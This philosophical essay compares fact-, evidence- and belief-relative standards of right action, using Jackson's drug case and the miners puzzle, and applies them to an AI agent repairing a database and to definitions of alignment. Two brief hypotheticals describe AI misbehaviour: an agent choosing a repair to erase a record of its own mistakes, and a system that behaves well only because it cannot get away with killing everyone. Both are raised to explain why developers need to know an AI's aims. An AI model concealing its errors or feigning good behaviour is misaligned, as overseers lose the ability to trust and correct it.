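# Objective and subjective "ought" as standards for judging what an AI system does

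## The question, the drug case and three standards

People often have to act without knowing everything that matters, and moral philosophers disagree about what makes an act right in those conditions. Some say it depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knows them, others say it depends on the available evidence, and others say it depends on the agent's own beliefs. The same disagreement comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. An AI system can wreck something while trying to help, because it has a false belief, and it can do something reckless that happens to turn out well. Whether it acted rightly in either case depends on the standard. The researcher Paul Christiano's influential definition of alignment, for instance, is based on what a system is trying to do for its operator, not on the results.

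Much of the philosophical discussion centers on one example. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, imagined a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Jill can choose from three drugs. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. What should she do? Mason (2017), in *Do the Right Thing*, quotes the passage and also credits Donald Regan, who published a version in 1980. Philosophers now call choices with this structure Jackson cases.

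It helps to put numbers on the results. Let a full cure be worth 100, a partial cure 80 and John's death −1000, and treat the partial cure from drug A as certain. Jill's evidence is whatever she has to go on, such as the medical literature and John's records. Her credences are her degrees of belief, each between 0 and 1. Jill has read the literature carefully, so her credences match her evidence: 0.5 that B is the cure and 0.5 that C is. The expected utility of an act is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up:

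- Drug A: 1 × 80 = 80
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450
- Drug C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450

Drug A comes out far ahead, and most people agree that Jill should prescribe it. But she is certain that A is not the best drug. One of the other two would do John more good, and she doesn't know which.

The exact numbers don't matter much. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) discusses a version by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who thinks that evidence determines what we ought to do. Zimmerman used 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one and −100 for death, so each risky drug has an expected utility of −25 and the safe one has 40. With the larger penalty for death used above, B has a higher expected utility than A only if Jill's credence that B is the cure is above about 0.98.

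Choosing the drug most likely to be best gives the wrong answer in Jill's case. Drug A has no chance of being the best, while B and C each have one chance in two, so she would choose B or C and gamble with John's life. Mason concludes that choosing reasonably under uncertainty doesn't even involve trying to approximate the choice that is in fact best. But in 1986 Fred Feldman still held that Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best.

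### Three standards in one formula

Let s be a possible state of the world, and let V(a, s) be the value of doing act a in that state. Jill has two states to consider, one in which B is the cure and one in which C is. On each of the three standards, she ought to do the act with the highest score, and the scores differ only in how they represent the state of the world.

- **Fact-relative:** V(a, s₀), where s₀ is the actual state, known or not.
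- **Evidence-relative:** Σ P(s) × V(a, s), where P(s) is the probability that the agent's evidence supports.
- **Belief-relative:** Σ C(s) × V(a, s), where C(s) is the agent's own credence, well founded or not.

The sums run over all possible states. The fact-relative score is the same sum with a weight of 1 on the actual state and 0 on every other state.

On Zimmerman's account, as Smith reports it, the probability of a claim is the degree of belief that the agent's evidence warrants, so P(s) is not a frequency in the world. Two doctors who have read different studies can therefore have different values of P(s) for the same patient without either making a mistake. C(s) is how confident the agent actually is, even if the reasons for that confidence are bad.

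These standards have several names. Mason calls them the actualist, prospective and subjective senses of "ought", and prospectivism is the view that the prospective, or evidence-relative, sense determines whether an act is right. Derek Parfit distinguished fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses of "wrong", as *not knowing everything that matters* explains in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts were true.

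Smith quotes a cruder version of the belief-relative standard from Zimmerman, on which an agent ought to do an act if and only if he believes that it is his best option. Jill doesn't believe this of drug B or drug C, and she is sure that it is false of drug A. So on this version there is no drug that she ought to prescribe. Weighting by credences avoids the problem because it gives A a score of 80 and B and C −450 each.

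V(a, s) is the same in all three formulas, so the standards differ only in how they treat ignorance and error about the facts. If a doctor has the false moral belief that it would be good for John to die, that belief doesn't change the value of John's death. Parfit also separated moral mistakes from factual ones, with a further "moral-belief-relative" sense for acts that the agent believes to be wrong.

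### The same choice for an AI agent

Suppose that a company asks an AI agent, a system that can run commands by itself, to repair a damaged database. The company is the agent's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Repair A goes back to an earlier copy and loses an hour of data. One of repairs B and C restores everything and the other erases everything, and the logs contain no evidence of which is which. If the company values restoring everything at 100, losing the hour at 80 and losing everything at −1000, the expected utilities are the same as Jill's, and repair A is the sensible choice.

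Jill's credences matched her evidence, so the evidence-relative and belief-relative standards agreed about her. They can come apart. Suppose that the agent misreads a log entry and becomes 99% confident that B is the repair that restores everything, when in fact it is C. Each standard now picks out a different repair:

| Standard | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | What the agent ought to do |
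|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative (C restores everything) | 80 | −1000 | 100 | C |
| Evidence-relative (0.5 for each) | 80 | −450 | −450 | A |
| Belief-relative (0.99 for B, 0.01 for C) | 80 | 89 | −989 | B |

An agent that follows its own credences will run repair B and erase the database. It will have done what it ought to do in the belief-relative sense, but not in the other two senses.

The agent may be able to learn more before choosing, for example by trying repair B on a copy. As Mason explains, Jackson treats gathering information as one more option with its own expected utility, so someone who acts in ignorance may have gone wrong earlier by not checking. A test that reveals the right repair leads to a result worth 100, minus any loss from testing. Given the evidence, the best option without the test is repair A at 80, so the test is worth running if that loss is less than 20.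 The agent's overconfident credences put B at 89, which makes B look better than A and makes the test seem worth at most 11.

### The act, the agent and the motive

Whether an act was right is a different question from whether the person who did it deserves praise or blame. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, someone takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, without knowing that it contains a deadly poison. This saves the baby's life, so it's hard to say that the act was wrong given the facts, but we can still criticise the person for being selfish. A kind person who leaves the baby with the candy shows good character, but the baby dies. A third person notices that the candy is marked as poisonous to infants but fails to infer that the baby is in danger. That person may mean well too, but has handled the evidence badly.

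*Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2010) links blame to how well a decision fits the evidence. In one example, a demon threatens to kill ten prisoners, and Sally can press one of three buttons. One of buttons A and B frees all ten and the other frees nobody, but Sally doesn't know which. Button C is sure to save nine. On this account, Sally would deserve blame for gambling on A even if A is the button that frees everyone. The link is imperfect, since a person might be reasonably mistaken about what rationality requires, and blaming them for that mistake would seem harsh.

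A doctor's motive is separate from the quality of her decision. Suppose Jill prescribes drug A, which her evidence favours, but does so for the bad reason that a partial cure will keep John coming back for paid appointments. Another doctor might make a dreadful decision from a kind motive, gambling on drug B because he badly wants John to be completely well.

The same goes for the database. One agent might choose repair A to protect the company's data, and another might choose it because the lost hour contains a record of the agent's own mistakes. Both run the same command, so someone who looks only at the command can't tell them apart. Even if it makes no sense to blame an AI system, its developers would still want to know whether it ran the right repair, whether it weighed its evidence well and what it was aiming at, because a failure in each would need a different fix.

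### What it means for an AI system to have credences

The belief-relative formula needs a value for C(s), and it isn't obvious that an AI system has one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers already describe AI systems in less loaded words, such as "probabilities" instead of credences and "goals" instead of desires. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. In this weaker sense, we can talk about an AI system's probabilities without first deciding whether it has a mind.

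Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish the mentalist view that a credence is a real psychological state that helps to cause behaviour from the behaviourist view that it is a number we work out from an agent's pattern of choices. They think that scientists who talk about a language model's confidence usually mean the mentalist kind, and that the evidence for such states was inconclusive. They also doubt the usual ways of measuring confidence, which are to ask a model how confident it is, to ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or to look at the probability it gives to the word "True". A model produces its text partly by chance, so it might have reported a different number on another try, and the user's settings affect how much its answers vary.

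The behaviourist reading requires less, and recent evidence for it is fairly good. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single hidden number for each case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weak models did much worse. For the best models, just asking for a probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power. But these were all one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are much simpler than a long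 repair job.

Copies of one model can end up with different credences, so it also matters whose credence C(s) is. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave came from which piece of reasoning they had just written. For the database repair, the relevant C(s) seems to belong to the running copy that read the logs, not to the model in general.

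A model could still state a probability that it doesn't use in its decisions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes the view of the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that a verbal report isn't enough for a belief, and that we should look for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for use by asking models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the information behind the decision, the decision would give no further evidence about whether the patient had the condition. It did give some, so the models' reports left out part of what guided their choices, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

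Even a genuine credence may not be the one that the evidence supports. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' probabilities with those that a rational agent would reach from the same starting point and the same results. They used an artificial science task with invented proteins so that models couldn't rely on memory. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Modern reasoning models got the probabilities exactly right where an exact calculation was possible, and came close on harder problems when they could also run code. So C(s) and P(s) can be nearly equal for a capable agent in a well-defined problem. Repairing a damaged database is less well defined, because the agent isn't given a starting probability or told how likely each log entry would be if repair B were the safe one.

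## The case for judging by the facts

Suppose drug B is the cure for John's skin complaint, though Jill can't know this. Objectivism is the view that the fact-relative "ought" settles whether an act is right, so it implies that Jill ought to prescribe drug B. Most people would be horrified if their own doctor took that gamble. Several well-known moral philosophers have still held this view, even though they knew about cases in which an agent lacks the relevant facts.

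G. E. Moore argued in 1912 that whether an act is right always depends on its actual consequences. Broad (1914) contrasted this with Bertrand Russell's theory, which took probable consequences into account, and found Moore's theory simpler but "at first sight, much more paradoxical". Moore accepted the paradox. He thought that if someone takes every care and an unforeseeable accident ruins the result, the person acted wrongly but isn't to blame. He also thought we can be justified in telling someone beforehand that they ought to do what will probably be best, even though that claim may turn out to be false.

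Objectivists needn't think only consequences matter. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, rejected Moore's idea that producing the most good is what makes acts right, but still judged acts by what actually happens. In Ross's example, someone has promised to return a book to a friend. He keeps the promise only if the friend receives the book. Trying to return it, or posting it in a way that will probably work, isn't enough. The sender hasn't done his duty if a dishonest postman steals a carefully packed book, but he has if a badly packed one arrives. "Success and failure are the only test," Ross wrote. His evidence was that the sender must replace the stolen book but needn't send a second copy of a book that arrived.

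This is a good argument, but someone who judges by evidence can answer it. The sender ought to pack and post the book carefully on Monday, and to send another once he hears of the theft. The second duty comes from his promise and his new evidence, so it doesn't show that he did anything wrong on Monday. Ross himself later abandoned the objective view in *Foundations of Ethics*, as Zimmerman notes in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*.

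Judith Jarvis Thomson came to a similar position by thinking about reasons. In *Goodness and Advice*, she holds that a reason for doing something is a fact that counts in favour of doing it. Suppose Alfred presses a doorbell to please Bertha, but the noise will only annoy her. Alfred thinks he has a reason to press it, but he has none. His false belief explains why he pressed the bell, but it doesn't count in favour of pressing it. On this view, a doctor who wrongly believes that drug C is the cure has no reason to prescribe it either. But Kiesewetter (2011) points out in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* that someone can accept this about reasons and still think that "ought" depends on what the agent knows. Kiesewetter also reports that in 2008, after decades as an objectivist, Thomson limited the facts relevant to "ought" to those that some human being could know.

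Peter Graham defended objectivism in a 2010 article and more fully in a short book, *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021). In the book, he defines it as the view that whether an act is wrong depends entirely on the agent's objective circumstances, which are all the facts except those about how the world seems to the agent. In one of his cases, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for a lost wallet. All of Chen's evidence suggests that flipping it will only turn on the light. But someone has wired the switch to a bomb, and flipping it will kill twenty innocent people. Objectivists generally think it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch.

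Graham's definition allows mixed views, on which both kinds of fact matter. He counts Jackson's view as mixed because it combines the agent's beliefs about the situation with the true value of the possible results. By that test, the evidence-relative and belief-relative formulas for Jill's choice are also mixed, because both use the true values.

### Inquiry, advice and hindsight

One argument for objectivism starts from what people do when they are unsure. When we try to find out whether a bridge is safe, we assume there is already an answer that doesn't depend on what we know. As Kiesewetter explains, objectivists think the question "What ought I to do?" works the same way. Jill might order a blood test to find out which drug to give John. If her present evidence settled what she ought to do, she would already have the answer, which is drug A, and the test would change the answer instead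 of revealing it. *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (Spelman 2017) summarises a related point from Graham (2010), that when new information changes our minds about a moral question, we often think we have found out what we were obligated to do all along.

But Jill's evidence can also explain why the blood test is worth running. Like trying a repair on a copy of the database, the test is worthwhile given what she knows, provided it costs less than 20. She can have a good reason to run it whether or not there is already a fact about which drug she ought to give.

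Objectivism gives a natural account of what Jill is looking for when she runs the test, but a poor account of why she should run it. Suppose that testing reduces the value of the outcome by 5, so that testing and then giving drug B is worth 95, while giving drug B straight away is worth 100. On the fact-relative standard, Jill ought to skip the test and give B, even though skipping it would be reckless. Kiesewetter notes the general problem in a footnote: if a lack of knowledge could play no part in what we ought to do, it seems that we never ought to learn anything.

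The argument from advice is harder to answer. If a colleague who knows that drug B is the cure walks in as Jill is about to prescribe drug A, the colleague would naturally say, "You ought to give him B." But if Jill's evidence determines what she ought to do, that seems false when the colleague says it, because her evidence still favours A. It would be very odd for the colleague to think, "She ought to give him A, but I'd better change that by telling her something." The colleague seems to be answering the same question Jill was asking, using facts she didn't have. Likewise, someone who knew about the bomb would tell Chen not to touch the switch.

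*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, a 2021 blog post about Graham's book, raises a serious problem for this argument, which is that ordinary usage also supports partly informed advisers who recommend the option with the highest expected value on their improved evidence. Suppose that Jill misreads a study, becomes confident that drug C is the cure and is about to give it. A colleague who has read the study properly, but doesn't know which drug is the cure, would say "You ought to give him A." That sounds just as correct as the better-informed colleague's advice, but on the fact-relative standard it is certainly false, because A is not the best drug. If ordinary talk about advice is evidence for objectivism, it is also evidence that the partly informed colleague's advice is true, which objectivists deny.

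The last of the three arguments is about hindsight. Jill gives John drug A and later learns that a patient's blood type determines which of the other drugs is the cure. For John, it was B. She might well say, "I should have given him B." Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, agrees that this is natural to say, but points out that John could just as naturally say that Jill did the right thing by prescribing the safe drug. On Mason's account, Jill is trying to learn from what happened, while John is interested in whether his doctor behaved rationally.

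Judging by the facts is more compelling when the mistake has a victim. Dorsey (2012), in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, describes a murder trial in which trustworthy witnesses and strong physical evidence all point to Dave, so we punish him. Years later, another man confesses that he framed Dave. Dorsey thinks we would say that we made the right decision on the evidence but still did the wrong thing. It's hard to imagine telling Dave that nobody had wronged him. Dorsey thinks that there is also a subjective "ought", but that the objective standard comes first, because deciding well on the evidence means being oriented towards what would be right if our beliefs were correct.

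### A criterion of rightness and a way to decide

Jill can't use any of this to choose a drug. Objectivists often reply that a theory of what makes acts right isn't meant to be a set of instructions as well. In *True and Useful* (2012), Fred Feldman discussed what he called the implementability problem, which is that people don't have enough information to choose their actions by applying a theory such as act-utilitarianism directly. He considered theories with two levels. The theoretical level states the conditions that make an act right and gives an account of objective obligation. The practical level is a method that people can use when they lack information, and it gives an account of subjective obligation.

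In Jill's case, the fact-relative formula would be the criterion of rightness, so drug B would be the right choice. Her decision procedure could be to maximize expected utility, which would lead her to choose drug A. Similarly, the best move in a chess position depends on how the game would go with perfect play, but nobody can work that out for most positions, so players choose rules of thumb that tend to lead to good moves.

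*Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012) supports Feldman's suggestion that the problem isn't limited to theories about consequences. Any plausible moral theory gives weight to some features that an agent may not know about. For example, someone who thinks we must keep our promises needs to say what to do when we can't remember exactly what we promised.

Kiesewetter is not satisfied with the related reply that Jill would merely deserve blame for not giving drug A. He asks how Jill could get from her beliefs about what she ought to do to the only sensible choice, drug A. Rational people intend to do what they conclude they ought to do. If Jill is an objectivist, she concludes that she ought not to give drug A. To act on that conclusion, she must choose B or C and accept an even chance of killing John. Kiesewetter therefore thinks that objectivism guides Jill towards a terrible decision, rather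 than merely failing to guide her.

Graham replies that we can combine an objective theory with a theory of decision. He compares problems like Jill's with that of a purely selfish person who comes to believe that only pleasure and pain affect how well her life goes. She can work out how pleasant each possible outcome would be, apply a reasonable decision theory to those values, and act on the result. Her theory of well-being is about the facts, not her evidence, but it still helps her decide under uncertainty. A conscientious person could use an objective moral theory in the same way.

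Graham argues that relying on decision theory to guide action is no objection to an objective theory, because every moral theory needs outside help. Even a theory based on the agent's beliefs is useless to someone who can't draw logical conclusions from it, and if we allow deductive reasoning as an aid, it's unclear why we shouldn't allow decision theory. I see no obvious flaw in this as a defence of the theory's usability. But it doesn't yet answer Kiesewetter, because Jill still has to explain why she follows a procedure that leads her to an act she knows to be wrong.

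### Weighing how serious each wrong would be

Graham answers that wrongs come in degrees. Giving John a partial cure when a full cure was available is a minor wrong, and killing him is a very grave one. A conscientious person wants to avoid acting wrongly and cares more about avoiding graver wrongs. So Jill should accept the certainty of a small wrong to avoid the risk of a much worse one. Graham's later chapter *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* develops the idea that the strength of a conscientious person's concern to avoid an option depends on how wrong it is.

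One simple way to measure the seriousness of a wrong is by its shortfall, which is the value of the best available act minus the value of the act that the agent chose. Decision theorists usually call this regret, though it has nothing to do with how anyone feels. In Jill's case the best available act is worth 100 whichever drug is the cure, so the shortfalls are:

| Act | Shortfall if B is the cure | Shortfall if C is the cure | Expected shortfall | Chance of acting wrongly |
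|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Drug B | 0 | 1100 | 550 | 0.5 |
| Drug C | 1100 | 0 | 550 | 0.5 |

If Jill went only by the last column, she would gamble on drug B or C, but drug A is by far the best choice once she considers how serious each wrong would be.

These figures are just the expected utilities subtracted from 100: 100 − 80 = 20, and 100 − (−450) = 550. This is not a coincidence. Let M(s) be the value of the best available act in state s. Then for any act a:

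1. Σ P(s) × [M(s) − V(a, s)] = Σ P(s) × M(s) − Σ P(s) × V(a, s).
2. The first sum on the right is the same for every act, so the act with the smallest expected shortfall is the act with the largest expected utility.

The proof assumes that the agent's options are fixed and that choosing one doesn't change the probabilities of the states. It also works with the agent's credences C(s) in place of P(s). So, given the same probabilities, an objectivist who minimizes expected shortfall and someone who maximizes expected utility will always choose the same drug. But the objectivist would call giving drug A a minor wrong that a conscientious doctor would choose, while the expected-utility maximizer would call it the right thing to do.

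The seriousness of a wrong can be measured by something other than lost value. If Jill becomes 99% confident that drug B is the cure, B's expected shortfall falls to 0.01 × 1100 = 11, which is less than drug A's 20. But she might think that killing a patient is ten times as serious as the value lost, in which case the figure for B is 110 and she should still give A. Someone who uses expected utility can reach the same answer by giving John's death a much lower value than −1000, so the two sides agree again once they use the same numbers for what matters.

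### What objectivism implies about Jill

Even with this reply, objectivism implies that Jill knowingly does something wrong. Graham argues that blameless wrongs shouldn't trouble objectivists, because they think such wrongs happen all the time. If a man leaves a cloakroom with someone else's identical jacket, and had no way of telling, he has violated the owner's rights, but it would be silly to be indignant with him. Jill's case differs somewhat, because she knows for certain that giving drug A is wrong, while the man doesn't know that he is doing anything wrong. A good person in her position would still give drug A, so objectivists have to accept the strange conclusion that a doctor can handle a difficult case perfectly while knowingly doing wrong.

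Spelman makes the point by appealing to how people talk about obligation. A doctor prescribes a drug that all her evidence suggests is safe and almost sure to work, and it kills the patient. We might admit she failed to do what was best, but Spelman thinks we wouldn't say she had violated a moral obligation. An objectivist can reply that we avoid saying this because it sounds like an accusation. But if we can already call the act that the facts favour "what was best", it's less clear why we need to call every other act wrong.

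On this view, whether an act is right depends on how it compares with the alternatives, so an act with a good result can still be wrong. If Jill gives John drug A, his skin gets much better and nobody is harmed, but she has acted wrongly because B would have cured him completely. A doctor who gambled on B without reading anything would have acted rightly, just as Ross's careless sender did his duty when the book arrived.

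A conscientious person may not care most about avoiding wrongdoing. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* gives a case in which someone will soon be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing. Judging by her past behaviour, she will wrongly choose to help a little. She then learns that, through no fault of her own, she may lose the ability to help at all. If that happened, she would do nothing, but she wouldn't be acting wrongly. If she cared most about avoiding wrongdoing, she ought to be pleased by this news, but a good person would think it was bad.

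The shortfall formula has the same flaw when the options change. Suppose helping a lot is worth 100, helping a little 60 and doing nothing 0. If she helps a little, her shortfall is 40. If she can't help at all, her shortfall is 0, although the result is worse by 60. The proof that shortfall and expected utility agree doesn't apply here, because it requires a fixed set of options.

The blog post concludes that a conscientious person is fundamentally concerned with which results are objectively better, not with right and wrong acts as such. This preserves much of objectivism's appeal. The value of John's recovery doesn't depend on Jill's evidence, and she wants to know about the drugs because she cares about his recovery. But someone who judges acts by the evidence can agree with all of that.

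### When the outcome is a matter of chance

So far, there has been a definite fact about which drug is the cure. The fact-relative formula V(a, s₀) relies on this, because s₀ is supposed to settle what would happen if Jill gave each drug. But there might not always be such a fact. Suppose that whether drug D works depends on a genuinely random process in the body, with a 90% chance of curing John and a 10% chance of doing nothing, which would be worth 0. Jill's alternative is drug A, which is certain to be worth 80.

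If Jill gives drug D and it fails, an objectivist who judges by actual results will conclude that she did the wrong thing. But if she gives drug A instead, the verdict depends on whether D would have cured John. If nothing at the time settled how the random process would go, there may be no true answer, and then the objectivist has nothing to compare her choice with.

Ross avoided this problem by assuming that every event has a cause. To the objection that a postman might freely decide to steal the book, he answered that the book's arrival would show that posting it was enough, given the trains, the postal workers and everything else. This answer doesn't work for a random process, because the same act in exactly the same conditions could succeed or fail.

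An objectivist could instead say that the relevant facts are the objective chances. Drug D then scores 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is more than 80, so Jill ought to give it even if it fails. This seems sensible, but it gives up Ross's idea that success is the test of whether someone has done their duty. It also brings objectivism closer to the evidence-relative standard, since both now use expected utility and differ only in the probabilities. Mason classifies a theory by Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies, which is based on objective probabilities, as a form of prospectivism. The two standards still disagree about Jill's original choice, because the objective chance that drug B will cure John is 1, while the probability given her evidence is 0.5.

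Much of the apparent randomness in software is more like drug B than drug D. A program usually calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, so there is a fact about what the program would have done, even if no one knows it.

### Outcome alignment

In AI alignment, the nearest thing to objectivism is "outcome alignment". A system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its principal wants, and in one common usage it has outcome alignment if it achieves what its principal wants. The agent that misread the log and erased the database had intent alignment but not outcome alignment. Other researchers use "outcome alignment" to mean achieving the principal's true goals, which may differ from the request. For example, a company that asks an agent to restore every record might have forgotten that it promised some customers to delete theirs.

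Some researchers want "alignment" to have this wider meaning. According to one participant, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI risk nonprofit, helped introduce the term because the older phrase "Friendly AI" made the problem sound like only a matter of giving AI good values. They wanted a name for the whole technical problem of making powerful AI systems safe and possible to direct. Defenders of a results-based definition argue that it keeps researchers focused on the outcomes people want from AI. A narrower definition is easier to work with, but a system could meet it and still do enormous damage. Wei Dai and Christiano discussed which definition to use.

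The obvious objection to judging only by results is that "aligned" sounds like a description of a system's aims. A system that wanted to kill everyone, but behaved well because it couldn't get away with killing them, might count as aligned. Its developers would still have good reason to worry about what it would do with more power. Defining alignment by results in every situation the system might face would help, but we would then need to know what it would do in situations nobody has seen.

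Outcome alignment isn't quite the same standard as objectivism, because a result can satisfy the principal without being the best one available. Suppose the agent runs repair A and loses an hour of data. The company may be happy with this and could reasonably say the agent achieved what the company wanted. But by the fact-relative standard, the agent still ought to have run the repair that would have restored everything.

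## The case for judging by the evidence or by the agent's beliefs

Objectivists have to say that Jill acts wrongly when she gives John drug A, even though they agree that a good doctor would give it. Many philosophers think it's more natural to say that she ought to give it. Prospectivists say she ought to because her evidence supports giving A. Subjectivists, who think the belief-relative "ought" settles whether an act is right, say she ought to because of how likely she thinks each result is. The two groups agree about Jill because her credences match her evidence. They also share several arguments against objectivism.

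### A guide that Jill can follow

Jackson's own argument was about guidance. Drug B may be the best drug for John, but that fact can't help Jill choose it, because she doesn't know it. In a passage that Mason quotes, Jackson wrote that a guide to action has to be "present to the agent's mind". Jill's probabilities meet this condition, unlike the fact about which drug would cure John.

In Jill's case caution costs little, since John is only left with a milder skin complaint. The miners case, which comes from Regan and Parfit, has higher stakes. In the version given by Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, an accident has trapped 100 miners in a shaft that is about to flood. They are either all in Shaft A or all in Shaft B, and you can block one shaft. If you block the one they are in, all 100 will live. If you block the empty one, all 100 will drown. If you block neither,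 both shafts will partly flood and 10 miners will die. Your evidence gives each shaft a probability of 0.5, so the expected numbers of survivors are:

- Block neither shaft: 90
- Block Shaft A: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50
- Block Shaft B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

You should block neither shaft, even though you know that blocking the correct one would save more people. Ten people now die if you block neither, but doing so still seems right. Blocking a shaft would have the better expected result only if you were more than 90% sure where the miners were.

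Someone could reply that there is no real disagreement here, because Jill ought to give B relative to the facts and A relative to her evidence. Kiesewetter accepts that we can use "ought" in these qualified ways, but he thinks that a person deciding what to do needs an unqualified "ought". Jill can consistently believe both qualified claims, but she can't rationally intend both to give drug A and not to give it, so her deliberation has to end in a single conclusion. He claims that this "ought" of deliberation depends on the agent's perspective, meaning facts about her beliefs, knowledge or evidence.

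The argument also counts against compromises that include some facts that Jill doesn't have, such as Thomson's later view that the relevant facts are those that some human being could know. Suppose Jill learns that a pharmacist in another city knows which drug is the cure, but she can't find out who the pharmacist is. If what the pharmacist knows helps to determine what Jill ought to do, she can work out that she ought not to give A, and she again has to gamble with John's life.

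### The new miners puzzle

An objectivist might accept that the facts can't guide us when we don't know them, but insist that we should follow the fact-relative "ought" whenever we do know what it requires. That sounds almost too obvious to deny. Muñoz and Spencer think that it's false, and they use the miners to show why:

1. The miners are in Shaft A or Shaft B. So there is one particular shaft that you objectively ought to block, although you can't tell which.
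2. If you ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then you ought to do the other thing too. For example, if you ought to go to Paris, then you ought to go to France.
3. Blocking Shaft A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking Shaft B. So you know for certain that you objectively ought to block a shaft.
4. But given your uncertainty, you shouldn't block a shaft.

In the original puzzle, an objectivist could blame the trouble on your not knowing which shaft you ought to block. Here you know for certain that you objectively ought to block a shaft, but doing so would still be reckless. Likewise, Jill knows that she objectively ought to give one of the two risky drugs, but she shouldn't give either of them.

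Step 2 is the weak point. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, and that would be worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter thought he ought to accept and write the review, but ought not to accept. If they are right, step 2 isn't true in general. The same could apply to the miners. If you would in fact block the empty shaft, blocking a shaft would kill 100 people, and it's hard to see why you ought to do that in any sense of "ought".

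Muñoz and Spencer defend step 2 partly by appealing to how we use words like "have to". If you don't have to wear a tie or a scarf, it follows that you don't have to wear a tie, as we would expect if their principle were true. They also say that the professor's problem doesn't carry over, because someone who knew all the facts would block the right shaft. This second reply isn't very convincing, because the person at the quarry doesn't know all the facts, and which shaft that person would pick is itself one of the facts. So the puzzle may depend on how we choose to use "ought" for acts that can be done in a good way or a terrible way.

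A companion case helps to show what is really doing the guiding. An avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in Cave C or Cave D, with a probability of 0.5 for each. You must choose which cave the rescue team visits first and whether the team takes snowmobiles. If it goes to the wrong cave first, 50 climbers will freeze. Another 10 will die on the way down unless the team has snowmobiles. The numbers of survivors are:

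| Choice | Right cave first | Wrong cave first | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With snowmobiles | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Without snowmobiles | 90 | 40 | 65 |

You don't know which complete plan is best, but you know you should send the snowmobiles, because they save ten more people whichever cave the team visits first. Blocking a shaft has no such advantage over blocking neither, since it could save ten more people or kill ninety more. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that your knowledge of the value of the results should guide you, and that your knowledge of what you objectively ought to do has no authority of its own.

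A footnote gives a variant of the case. Suppose your record shows that when you send snowmobiles, you choose the wrong cave 90% of the time because of an unconscious wish to see them in a majestic empty cavern. Without snowmobiles, you choose the wrong cave half the time. Sending them gives 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 expected survivors, compared with 65 if you leave them behind. So you should leave them behind, although for either cave the rescue would go better with them. Even the rule of choosing an option that is better in every case gives the wrong answer here, and we need to weigh the results by their probabilities.

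### Mason's case for prospectivism

Zimmerman thinks there must be one overall moral obligation, which is what a morally conscientious person mainly cares about, and that it depends on the evidence. Mason agrees that this view, prospectivism, is the best account of rightness, but doesn't think Jackson's argument about guidance can establish it. An agent may be unable to work out what the evidence-relative "ought" requires, just as it may be unable to work out what the objective "ought" requires.

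Holly Smith showed this with a case built like Jackson's, and Mason gives a simpler version. One treatment will probably leave the patient without a foot. Of the other two, one will cure the patient and one will kill. This time Jill has enough evidence to work out which is which, but she isn't able to do the reasoning. She knows that a more reasonable doctor could, so she knows that her evidence doesn't support the first treatment, and she should still choose it. If Jackson's case refutes objectivism, this one seems to refute prospectivism. Mason responds that the cases refute neither theory, because both theories describe a target, and it's no objection to a target that some people can't work out how to hit it.

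Mason's own argument is about how rightness relates to goodness. A tennis player might have three strategies to choose from. The first will win her a lot of points but lose the match. One of the other two will win the match easily and the other will lose it badly, but she can't tell which is which. If only winning matters, she should gamble on one of those two. But nobody thinks John's health is like this, with a full cure counting for everything and a partial cure for nothing. He can be better or worse off by degrees. If the amount of goodness is what matters, it would be irrational to risk nearly all of it for a chance of a little more.

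Mason compares this with a company that uses software to invest its money. If the directors care only about profit, they will want a program that balances possible gains against possible losses, rather than one that acts only when the largest possible gain is certain, or one that always picks the investment most likely to do best. Mason thinks morality should deal with risk in the same way, at least where it's concerned with how much good people do.

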